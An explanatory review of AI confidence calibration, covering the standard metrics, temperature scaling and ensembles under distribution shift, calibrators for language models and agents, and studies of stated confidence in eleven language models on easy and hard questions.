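# How well AI confidence tracks accuracy in unfamiliar situations and under time limits

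## What it means for confidence to match accuracy

Many AI systems estimate how likely their answers are to be right. An image classifier computes a probability for each possible label, a chatbot will give a percentage if the user asks for one, and a Go program keeps a running estimate of its chance of winning. In this report, confidence means the probability a system gives, in words, numbers or internal scores, that its answer or action is right. People and software act on that probability. When confidence is low, a clinic may pass a diagnosis to a doctor, and a coding agent (a language model that works through many steps with tools) may stop and ask before it changes a file. These practices depend on confidence matching accuracy, and the match is most in doubt when a situation is unlike the system's training or leaves it little time.

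Weather forecasters faced the problem of matching confidence to accuracy long before computer scientists did. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that compares 123 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. Rain fell after 8 of the 15 forecasts that gave it a 40 to 49 percent chance, or 53 percent of the time, so the forecaster's estimates in that range were a little low.

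Neural networks tend to be overconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared a small image classifier of an older design with a 110-layer one. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the small network's confidence closely matched its accuracy. They suggest this happens because a network that already labels nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident in those labels.

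Developers seldom publish comparisons of their language models' confidence and accuracy. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports on nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results, though they acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases elsewhere.

### Calibration, discrimination and three scores

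Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. If a system gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 of them should be right, and the same should hold at every other level:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Calibration is a property of groups of answers. Brom (2026) concludes in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that a user can learn from calibration how often answers at a given confidence are right, but not whether any particular one is. A single wrong answer given with 0.8 confidence therefore doesn't show that a system is miscalibrated.

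Calibration alone can be of little use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30 percent of answers that are wrong. That requires discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones, regardless of its average confidence.

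Overconfidence, the simplest measure, is mean confidence minus the share of answers that are right. A negative result means underconfidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) take this measure from psychology in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, a system can be far too sure on some questions and far too unsure on others and still score zero.

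Expected calibration error, or ECE, avoids the cancelling by sorting answers into groups ("bins") of similar confidence and measuring the gap inside each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{mean confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of answers and n_m is the number in bin m. A perfect score is zero, but the result depends on how wide the bins are, and a model can bring it close to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence for every answer.

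The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence p_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a system gets the lowest expected score by reporting its true chance of success. If that chance is q and the system reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The system's report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A system that guesses at random among four options and reports 0.25 has an expected score of 0.1875. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used that figure as a baseline for 15 recent models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and five of the models did worse.

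AUROC, finally, measures discrimination alone. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

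An AUROC of 0.5 means the confidence ranking is no better than guessing, and 1 means it places every correct answer above every incorrect one. Only the order matters, so adding the same amount to every confidence does not change AUROC.

### Two agents with the same gap

Suppose an agent reports 0.8 confidence on each of 100 tasks and solves 50. A second agent also solves 50 of 100, but it reports 0.9 on the tasks it will solve and 0.7 on those it will fail. Both have a mean confidence of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.5, so both are overconfident by 30 percentage points on average.

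The first agent's Brier score is 0.34, the average of fifty terms of 0.04 (0.2²) and fifty of 0.64 (0.8²). The second agent's score is 0.25, the average of fifty terms of 0.01 (0.1²) and fifty of 0.49 (0.7²). The first agent has an AUROC of 0.5 because it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. The second has an AUROC of 1 because it is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one.

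The simplest way to rescale reported confidence, which Guo and colleagues call histogram binning, is to replace each number with the agent's success rate on earlier tasks where it reported that number. The first agent always reports 0.8, which becomes 0.5. The second agent's 0.9 becomes 1 and its 0.7 becomes 0.

| | First agent | Second agent | First, rescaled | Second, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
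| Overconfidence | 30 points | 30 points | 0 | 0 |
| ECE (ten bins) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

After rescaling, the second agent's confidence perfectly predicts whether it will succeed. The first agent's confidence is calibrated but still doesn't indicate which tasks it will fail. No rescaling could fix this, because rescaling always converts equal confidence reports to the same number.

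Before rescaling, ECE gives the larger error to the agent with the more useful confidence. With two wide bins instead of ten, both agents would score 0.30. The Brier score can be split into three terms, as *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, and equals calibration plus uncertainty minus resolution. Uncertainty is 0.25 for both agents because each succeeds half the time. The first agent has a calibration term of 0.09 and a resolution of zero, while the second has 0.25 for each. Rescaling removes the calibration term, so the agents' scores then differ only in resolution, which measures how well the reports separate successes from failures.

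Some rescaling methods would not work on the second agent. Temperature scaling, a popular method, divides the system's raw score by a single constant. In a yes-or-no prediction, it can pull 0.7 towards 0.5 but never below it. Platt scaling adds a second constant that shifts the scores, so it can move 0.7 towards 0 while moving 0.9 towards 1.

All of these methods learn from past results, and Guo and colleagues assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Silva Filho and colleagues likewise leave most kinds of changed data outside their survey. This is a problem in unfamiliar situations, where a correction that fitted earlier tasks may no longer fit, and it is one reason for the interest in AUROC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because a model's confidence values are often too high or too low even when they rank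 its answers well. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think AUROC is less useful in deployment, where someone has to act on the values themselves. Each view is right for its purpose. The values can be corrected if suitable data exist, but an agent that acts before then will rely on inaccurate ones.

### Where the number comes from

Researchers read confidence from four places, and the readings need not agree.

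A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens (pieces of text). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often correct for length. They also have to decide which tokens count as the answer, and many commercial models do not provide the probabilities. Even a field labelled "confidence" needs checking, because it may not be a raw probability. Brom describes Jev, a commercial model that chooses among options supplied by the caller and rescales its top probability so that an even spread over the options becomes zero. With four options, a top probability of 0.7 is reported as 0.6.

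Asking the model to state its confidence as a number works on nearly any task and needs no access to its internals. The number changes with the wording of the prompt, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that it may partly reflect the model following instructions. The timing of the question also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) separates confidence stated before an attempt from confidence stated afterwards, when the model can see its own answer. A model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

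A third signal is the share of runs that give the most common answer when the model is asked the same question several times. With five runs, this share can only be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent, so the scale is coarse. Agreement also mainly measures consistency, and a model with a fixed misconception may give the same wrong answer all five times.

Game-playing and planning systems produce a value estimate, which predicts how well a position or action will turn out. Some base it partly on rollouts, which simulate what could happen from the current situation, so the estimate depends on the simulation's assumptions, including how the opponent will play. If the estimate is a chance of winning, the program should win about 80 percent of the positions it values at 0.8. An estimate in points or rewards must be converted to a probability before it can be tested this way.

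### Why an inflated number leads to bad decisions

Suppose an action brings a gain G if it succeeds and a loss L if it fails, while doing nothing brings zero. With a probability of success p, the expected result of acting is pG − (1 − p)L. That is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

The rule applies a principle that *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out for classifiers: choose the option with the lowest expected cost. If a failure does four times as much harm as a success does good, the threshold is 0.8. A test-setter can also choose the threshold first and derive the penalty from it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, then giving one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know", and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.9, the penalty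 is 9 points. Most benchmarks have no penalty for mistakes, so the threshold is zero and a model that doesn't know the answer does best by guessing.

The formula requires the true probability, but an agent has only its confidence. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that a decision-maker who has only a calibrated score can use it in place of the true probability. If the score is not calibrated, the best rule based on it is to recalibrate it and then apply the threshold, according to *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025).

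With a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, the rule's threshold is 0.75. The first agent, whose confidence is 0.8 throughout, attempts everything and scores 50 − 150 = −100. Calibrating it by rescaling its confidence to 0.5 prevents this loss, but it then attempts nothing and scores zero. The second agent attempts only the tasks where its confidence is 0.9 and scores 50. It skips the others only because the threshold happens to be above its inflated confidence of 0.7. If the loss is 1, the threshold drops to 0.5, so the agent attempts all 100 tasks and breaks even. Rescaling its confidence brings its score back to 50.

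In both bad cases, the agent followed the correct rule but put the wrong number into it. Barkan and colleagues found this pattern in language models offered paid coding contracts. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of how likely they were to succeed, but those estimates were too high.

A threshold chosen from data can fail to deliver the intended accuracy. Brom tested thresholds meant to guarantee a certain accuracy among the answers a system accepts. Thresholds that only met the target on a calibration sample failed to keep the guarantee in 147 of 190 evaluations, while a method that requires a statistical safety margin kept it in all 190.

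### Hard, unfamiliar, or short of time

People often confuse hard tasks, unfamiliar tasks and tasks with too little time. A task is hard when even a system that has handled many similar ones has a low chance of success. It is unfamiliar when it differs from the data used to train or calibrate the system, a difference researchers call distribution shift. A task that is neither hard nor unfamiliar may still leave too little time to work it out.

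Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies difficulty while keeping the kind of question the same. The model is told a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the best achievable chance of being right. Coming within 20 years is easy for a man who has reached 80, but coming within a year is very hard when the model knows only the person's sex. More training or time would not help much, because human lifespans are themselves uncertain.

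Requests in another language can be unfamiliar to an AI without being obviously harder. Brom set a threshold for Jev on English requests so that 95 percent of the accepted answers would be right. The threshold achieved that accuracy in 8 of 51 other language settings. The requests were everyday ones of the same types, and a native speaker would presumably not have found them any harder.

Overconfidence tends to grow as tasks get harder, because accuracy usually falls more than confidence does. Unfamiliar tasks are usually harder, so greater overconfidence on them may only reflect difficulty. To show that unfamiliarity itself makes confidence less reliable, a researcher has to compare familiar and unfamiliar tasks on which the system is about equally accurate, or at least report discrimination (how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones) alongside the gap between confidence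 and accuracy.

A reasoning budget is different from a limit on elapsed time. It caps the number of tokens a model may generate before it must answer. Barkan and colleagues, for instance, gave some models 4,096 tokens for reasoning and a limit of 70 tool calls on each software task. The software didn't change while the model worked, so the problem would have been the same even if the model had taken an hour to generate those tokens.

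A deadline is the time after which an answer is no longer used and a preset fallback action replaces it. At 50 tokens a second, generating 4,096 tokens takes about 82 seconds, and if the situation changes in that time, a plan that was right at the start may be wrong when it is finished. Confidence in the answer then differs from confidence in the action. An agent that is 90 percent likely to find the right move but 30 percent likely to find it too late has a 63 percent chance of success, if the two are independent. If the fallback is worth F rather than zero, the agent should act only when its probability of success, p, exceeds (L + F)/(G + L), where G is the gain from success and L is the loss from failure. With a gain of 1, a loss of 3 and a fallback worth 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.875. An agent could be perfectly calibrated about its answers and still misjudge this choice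 if it cannot estimate well how long its own thinking will take.

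## Classifiers and language models tested on data unlike their training data

Training shapes what a network does with inputs like those in its training set. On other inputs, its confidence depends on how it extrapolates. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common kind of network can approach certainty as inputs move far from the training data. These networks are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

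### Why a network can be sure of something it has never seen

As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, each of the network's outputs is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. The switching points divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions. Multiplying every value in an input by a growing factor α moves the input outwards in a straight line and eventually into a region that it never leaves. In that region, the network's logits (its raw scores for each label, before conversion into probabilities) change linearly with α. The leading label's advantage therefore grows in proportion to α, apart from a constant that matters less and less.

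With two labels, the network converts a logit difference of d into confidence like this:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

With two labels, a score difference of 2 gives 88 percent confidence. Far from the training data, tripling the input roughly triples the difference to 6, which gives 99.75 percent, even though the larger input provides no more evidence for the label. A radial basis function network instead scores an input by its distance from stored examples. Far from the data, all its scores approach zero, so the confidence spreads evenly over the labels.

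Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover ordinary images. It applies even less directly to language models, whose input comes from a fixed list of tokens. But Hein and colleagues found high confidence on real images too. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. Its average confidence was 95 percent on new photographs from those categories and 80 percent on pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of them.

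They then trained networks to spread their confidence evenly over the labels when shown random noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. This cut average confidence on images of house numbers to 26 percent with no loss of accuracy on the original task. It helped less on CIFAR-100, whose photographs show other categories but look much more like the training set. Average confidence there stayed at 76 percent.

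### Temperature scaling and its limits

By then, a simple correction for overconfidence on familiar data already existed. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 how well temperature scaling works. With several labels, dividing each logit z by the constant T, called the temperature, gives:

$$\text{confidence} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A T above 1 lowers confidence without changing which label the model ranks first. The developer picks the T that best fits a held-out set of labelled examples. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, this reduced ECE from 0.165 to 0.013.

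A fixed T can't prevent the extrapolation that Hein and colleagues described. With T = 2, a logit difference of 2 gives 73 percent confidence instead of 88, but tripling the difference still raises confidence to 95 percent. A more common problem is that T closes the gap between confidence and accuracy only on the held-out examples. If blur later lowers accuracy by 30 points and confidence by only 10, the gap reopens, and the developer could not have predicted this from the original examples.

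Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured this by applying 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities to test images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. They compared uncorrected networks with several alternatives, including temperature scaling, dropout (averaging many runs with random units switched off) and ensembles of ten networks, each trained from a different random starting point. The table gives the median and upper-quartile ECE across the corrupted versions of each dataset. A quarter of the versions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

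| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still beat no correction on these images, but it removed a smaller share of the error where the error was large. On CIFAR-10 it cut the median ECE by 61 percent and the upper quartile by only 38 percent. But when the researchers replaced some of the data in a third dataset, of clicks on online advertisements, with random values, the temperature-scaled network had a worse median ECE than the uncorrected one (0.113 against 0.097) and a worse Brier score. Good calibration on familiar data was generally a poor guide to calibration after a shift. Corrupted images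 are also harder to classify, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline came from unfamiliarity itself.

### What ensembles add

An ensemble averages the probabilities of its members. Separately trained networks have all fitted the same training data, but they can extrapolate differently. If one assigns a 95 percent probability that a blurred picture shows a cat and another assigns a 95 percent probability that it shows a dog, the average is close to an even split. A single network has no other predictions to average with its own, and Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the number of filters in their networks brought no improvement under medium or heavy corruption.

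Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit of much larger ones, but they still need five times the computing and storage of a single network. The networks in an ensemble can also make the same mistake. In a test on bacterial DNA, the researchers trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria and then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes. Ensembles did best, yet fewer than 65 percent of their predictions made with at least 90 percent confidence were right. On the advertisement data, ensembles weren't the best calibrated method, as dropout had a lower ECE.

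### Training a language model to predict what it knows

For language models, an option that takes less computation is to train a single predictor on the model's own record of right and wrong answers. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did this with a 52-billion-parameter model in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and calculated the share that were right. Then they added an output to the model and fine-tuned the model to predict that share from the question alone. They called the prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer.

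P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but it was often poorly calibrated on other kinds of task, where it was mostly underconfident. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, P(IK) was low for nearly everything. Its AUROC was 0.61 on LAMBADA, compared with 0.86 on trivia.

Arithmetic showed a different pattern. The trivia-trained predictor was very good at separating problems the model could solve from those it couldn't, with an AUROC of 0.93. But its Brier score improved from 0.194 to 0.042 once the training data included arithmetic and two other new tasks. Since the predictor already ranked the problems well, most of its error came from giving the wrong level of confidence.

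The wider training also helped on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Kadavath and colleagues left out of both training sets. AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.75 and calibration improved, but the predictor went from mostly underconfident to overconfident. A developer therefore can't correct for unfamiliar tasks by subtracting a fixed margin from every prediction, because the predictor may already be underconfident.

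### Moving a calibrator to a new task

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly found that a calibrator (any correction or predictor fitted to past outcomes) still helps on a new task, but helps less the more that task differs from the original. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a correction on one set of questions and applied it to others. The correction transferred fairly well between general trivia and science questions, but less well when one of the sets was PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and things. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested predictors within one subject area at a time, and they still did worse on an unseen dataset than on the one they were trained on. After training on mathematics, the method in *CALIBER* (2026) had a lower ECE on graduate-level science and trivia questions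 than the strongest rival that reports a single confidence, but its confidence still differed visibly from its accuracy.

Calibration on unfamiliar data seems to depend on how developers build the calibrator. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate companion model to judge a language model's answers to mathematics problems, then tested it on factual questions. The companion's ECE was 0.104, compared with 0.176 for a conventional correction applied after training, and 0.354 and 0.483 for two methods that reward the language model itself for calibrated confidence. These figures come from the companion's developers, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

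Agents are harder to transfer to, judging by *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026). Its calibrators use up to 48 features of an agent's run to predict success. The researchers tested them on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and several steps:

| Source of confidence on GAIA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities from the last step | 0.382 | 0.607 |
| Calibrator trained on knowledge tasks | 0.255 | 0.620 |
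| Calibrator trained on reasoning tasks | 0.258 | 0.619 |
| Calibrator trained on GAIA, all features | 0.169 | 0.620 |
| Calibrator trained on GAIA, selected features | 0.142 | 0.686 |

The transferred calibrators removed about a third of the calibration error and left discrimination almost unchanged. In the truth-aligned study, corrections from other question sets likewise cut ECE by 13.9 points on average but raised AUROC by only 0.24 points. Transferred calibrators thus mostly reduce an agent's or model's overconfidence across the board, which is useful, but they add little information about which answers are wrong. Variety in the training data may help. The lowest ECE on GAIA that *Agentic Confidence Calibration* reports came from a calibrator trained on a mix of other domains. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) applies the idea of varied training data to models, training one predictor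 on the successes and failures of many models.

Some results are more encouraging. Kadavath and colleagues found that the same temperature, 2.5, largely corrected a chat-trained model's calibration on three evaluations. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025), which uses calibrated confidence to guide a model's choice of tokens, got nearly the same performance from a general set of instructions as from examples of the target task. The paper's hypothesis is that token probabilities relate to correctness in similar ways across settings. This may well hold for single tokens but not for an agent's whole run, because the run's success also depends on the tools and the environment.

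Calibrators can stop fitting new data because they were right only on average, with opposite errors in different groups cancelling out. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, examined a predictor that looked well calibrated on answers to computer-security questions, with average confidence of 76 percent and accuracy of 75 percent. But where the model's written reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, only 50 percent were right, compared with 91 percent of the rest. The first group must therefore have made up about 39 percent of the answers. If new questions raised that share to 80 percent, accuracy would drop to 58 percent while confidence stayed at about 76 percent. Correcting each group separately protects against this, provided the developer has identified the right groups.

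### When the success rate changes

Calibration can also fail when only the overall success rate changes. Suppose an agent succeeds on 500 of 1,000 tasks, and a predictor reports 0.8 for 200 of the successes and 50 of the failures. Those reports are calibrated, since 200 out of 250 is 80 percent. If the agent then succeeds on only 200 of the next 1,000 tasks, and the predictor still reports 0.8 for 40 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures, it reports 0.8 for 80 successes and 80 failures. Tasks given 0.8 now succeed only 50 percent of the time. AUROC stays the same because it compares successes with failures regardless of how many there are of each.

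The correction multiplies the odds of each report p by a ratio r, which depends on the old and new success rates:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = r\,\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad r = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

In the example, r is 0.25, so odds of 4 to 1 (a probability of 0.8) become even odds (0.5). The correction requires the new success rate, which usually means checking the outcomes of some new tasks. About 100 outcomes are enough to estimate a rate near one half to within 10 percentage points. The correction also assumes that new successes look like old successes to the predictor, and new failures like old failures. A new agent whose failed runs look unusually tidy would violate that assumption.

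*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026), a single-author September preprint, tested the correction on new agents. It audits a predictor that reads the first steps of a coding agent's run and stops the run once it is at least 95 percent confident of success or failure. Stopping early saves money only if that confidence is right. Cao trained the predictor on nine agents and applied it to a tenth, rotating through all ten, using 4,989 recorded runs on 500 software tasks.

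On new agents, the predictor's confidence averaged only 1.9 points above the actual rate when it predicted success, but the gap was 10.6 points when it predicted failure. Adjusting for each new agent's true success rate reduced the gaps to 1.7 and 4.2 points, so the change in success rate accounted for much of the error on predictions of failure. However, Cao calculated those rates from the outcomes the predictor was supposed to forecast, so nobody could make this adjustment before running the new agent.

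The averages also hid overconfident forecasts for two agents. When the predictor forecast success for GPT-5 mini, its average confidence was about 97 percent, but only 78 percent of those runs succeeded. Its forecasts of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were also overconfident. After the correction, gaps of about 14 and 11 points remained, and they persisted when Cao changed the training agents, the tasks and most of the stopping thresholds. Most agents showed no such problem. When one predictor scored two new agents, its errors on them typically differed by 2 to 4 points, too little to meet the standard Cao had set in advance for broad variation.

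For those two agents, a developer would have to check how often the confident predictions come true, as well as knowing the overall success rate. It is still unclear whether the errors come from the agents or from this set of tasks. On TerminalBench, a second benchmark, the predictor was never confident enough to forecast success for GPT-5 mini. It forecast failure for Claude Opus 4.6 in 45 runs, too few to distinguish the 6-point gap from zero.

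## Eleven language models on easy and hard questions

Most people who use a chatbot can ask it how sure it is, even though they can't train a predictor on its past answers. Michael and colleagues tested how closely this stated confidence follows accuracy as questions get harder. They preregistered the study, committing to a set of analyses in advance.

Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 answered six sets of English questions. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and two versions of Claude Sonnet were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The other six were chat models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. On most sets, each model wrote a short explanation, chose an answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

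Michael and colleagues report average confidence of 88 percent and accuracy of 79 percent. Weighting their results for each set by its number of questions gives lower levels, about 81 and 72 percent, but the same gap of 9 points. The gap varied a great deal between sets. These are averages over the eleven models:

| Question set | Task | Accuracy (%) | Confidence (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
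| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 58.6 | 84.0 | +25 |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 52.1 | 68.9 | +17 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82.0 | 92.4 | +10 |
| LifeEval | Guessing an age at death | 53.4 | 60.6 | +7 |
| SciQ | Science trivia | 96.2 | 91.0 | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 94.4 | 82.0 | −12 |

The models were overconfident on the four harder sets and underconfident on the two easy ones. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. The 9-point average therefore depends on the mix of questions. BoolQ and HaluEval supplied about two thirds of the questions, and the same models would have been underconfident on a test made up only of reading passages.

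In HaluEval, unlike the other sets, the researchers supplied the answers and told the model that each was its own earlier answer. About half were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence in all the answers averaged 96 percent, while o3's averaged 54 percent, close to the share that were true.

The logic puzzles show that difficulty depends on the model. Four models solved at least 95 percent of them, and their average confidence of 94 percent was about right. The other seven solved 37 percent on average but were 78 percent confident. The researchers dropped every puzzle that any model failed to answer in a usable form, which left only 86 of the original 230. Even with so few puzzles, chance would typically move one model's score by about 5 points, far less than the 41-point gap between the seven models' average confidence and accuracy.

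### How LifeEval changes only the difficulty

The sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. In LifeEval, where the model guesses an age at death from a person's sex and an age already reached, only the difficulty changes. To score a guess ŷ with a permitted error of r years (the radius), the researchers take the range from ŷ − r to ŷ + r and use the life tables to add up the probability of dying at each age i in it:

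$$p = \sum_{i=\hat{y}-r}^{\hat{y}+r} S_i\, q_i$$

Here S_i is the probability that a person of that sex who has reached the stated age lives to age i, and q_i is the probability of then dying at that age. Suppose for simplicity that people who reach 100 have a 40 percent chance of dying at each age from then on. For a person who has reached 100, a guess of 101 with a radius of one year covers ages 100, 101 and 102, and has a probability of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.36 × 0.4, or 78.4 percent. A model that gave this guess 60 percent confidence would be underconfident by about 18 points.

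The best possible guesses would score 56.8 percent on average. Reasoning and chat models both came close to that, so the large differences between them lie in their confidence:

| LifeEval average | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Hard-easy slope | 0.168 | 0.732 |

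The last row gives the slope, which is the number of points overconfidence rises for each one-point fall in the best achievable chance of being right. A slope of zero means confidence falls as much as the chance of success, and a slope of about 1 means it doesn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its average confidence of 80 percent hardly changed with difficulty. The groups aren't sharply divided. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, had a slope of 0.192, lower than Claude Sonnet 4's 0.327.

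At the hardest level, where the guess had to be within one year, the eleven models were 34.2 percent confident on average, but the true probability of being right was 9.6 percent. At the easiest level, within 20 years, confidence was 80.5 percent and the true probability was 92.0 percent. The true probability rose by 82 percentage points, but confidence rose by only 46. If confidence rose in a straight line with the true probability between these two results, the models would be overconfident when their chance of being right was below about 66 percent and underconfident when it was higher.

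Some models may have done well because they had memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 search the models' explanations for specific table values. It found strong evidence of them in about 71 percent of DeepSeek-R1's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses and half of o3's. It found almost none in the responses of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which still had an ECE of 0.040 and a slope of 0.180. Memorisation therefore can't explain all of the reasoning models' advantage.

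LifeEval tests only one kind of uncertainty. A model can answer well by estimating how much human lifespans vary, even if it cannot detect gaps in its own knowledge.

### Noise or bias?

A perfectly calibrated model can show the hard-easy effect. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, with a 90 percent chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 50 percent chance. The model has only a clue to each question's type, and the clue is right three times in four. When the clue indicates "easy", the chance of a right answer is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 80 percent. When it indicates "hard", the chance is 60 percent. A model that reports 80 percent confidence in the first case and 60 percent in the second is calibrated.

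Now a researcher sorts the questions by their true difficulty:

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90% | 75% | −15 points |
| Hard questions | 50% | 65% | +15 points |
| All questions | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The gaps appear because a model with an imperfect clue does best to keep its reports closer to the average than the true chances are. Michael and colleagues consider this regression to the mean the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect in people. If it also explains the effect in models, some of their overconfidence on hard tests comes from noise in the clue, and a researcher who uses only hard questions will find overconfidence even in a calibrated model.

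This explanation fits the logic puzzles fairly well. The seven models that struggled were given no difficulty labels, and their average confidence of 78 percent would have been about right for the study as a whole.

This explanation fits LifeEval less well, because each question includes the person's age and the radius, so nothing about its difficulty is hidden. The reasoning models adjusted their confidence almost fully on the same questions, so missing information didn't force the chat models to adjust less. Noise around a correct average also can't explain why the chat models' mean confidence was 14 points above their mean score.

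Across all eleven models, confidence was 7 points too high on LifeEval as a whole and 25 points too high at the hardest level. Roughly 7 of those 25 points come from general overconfidence, and the rest arise because confidence falls too little as questions get harder. Subtracting 7 points from every reported confidence level would remove the general overconfidence but worsen the underconfidence on easy questions.

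### Newer models on harder tests

ffrench-Constant and colleagues included newer models, from 2025 and 2026, in ConfidenceBench. Fifty of its 200 private questions are about facts that a model has almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The stronger models typically gave these answers 25 percent confidence, which is right for a blind guess among four options, and were slightly underconfident because they guessed right more often than that. Very hard questions therefore don't always produce overconfidence. When a question is obviously unanswerable, a good model's confidence can fall far enough.

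Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. Its confidence was mostly near 25 percent or above 80 percent, and it was severely overconfident about physical scenarios and the exact wording of well-known books.

The random-guessing baseline of 0.1875 is a harsh comparison for the five models that did worse than it. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent would also do worse, with a Brier score of 0.24. A fairer baseline is the score each model would get by always reporting its own accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than that baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro about matched it, and only Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse.

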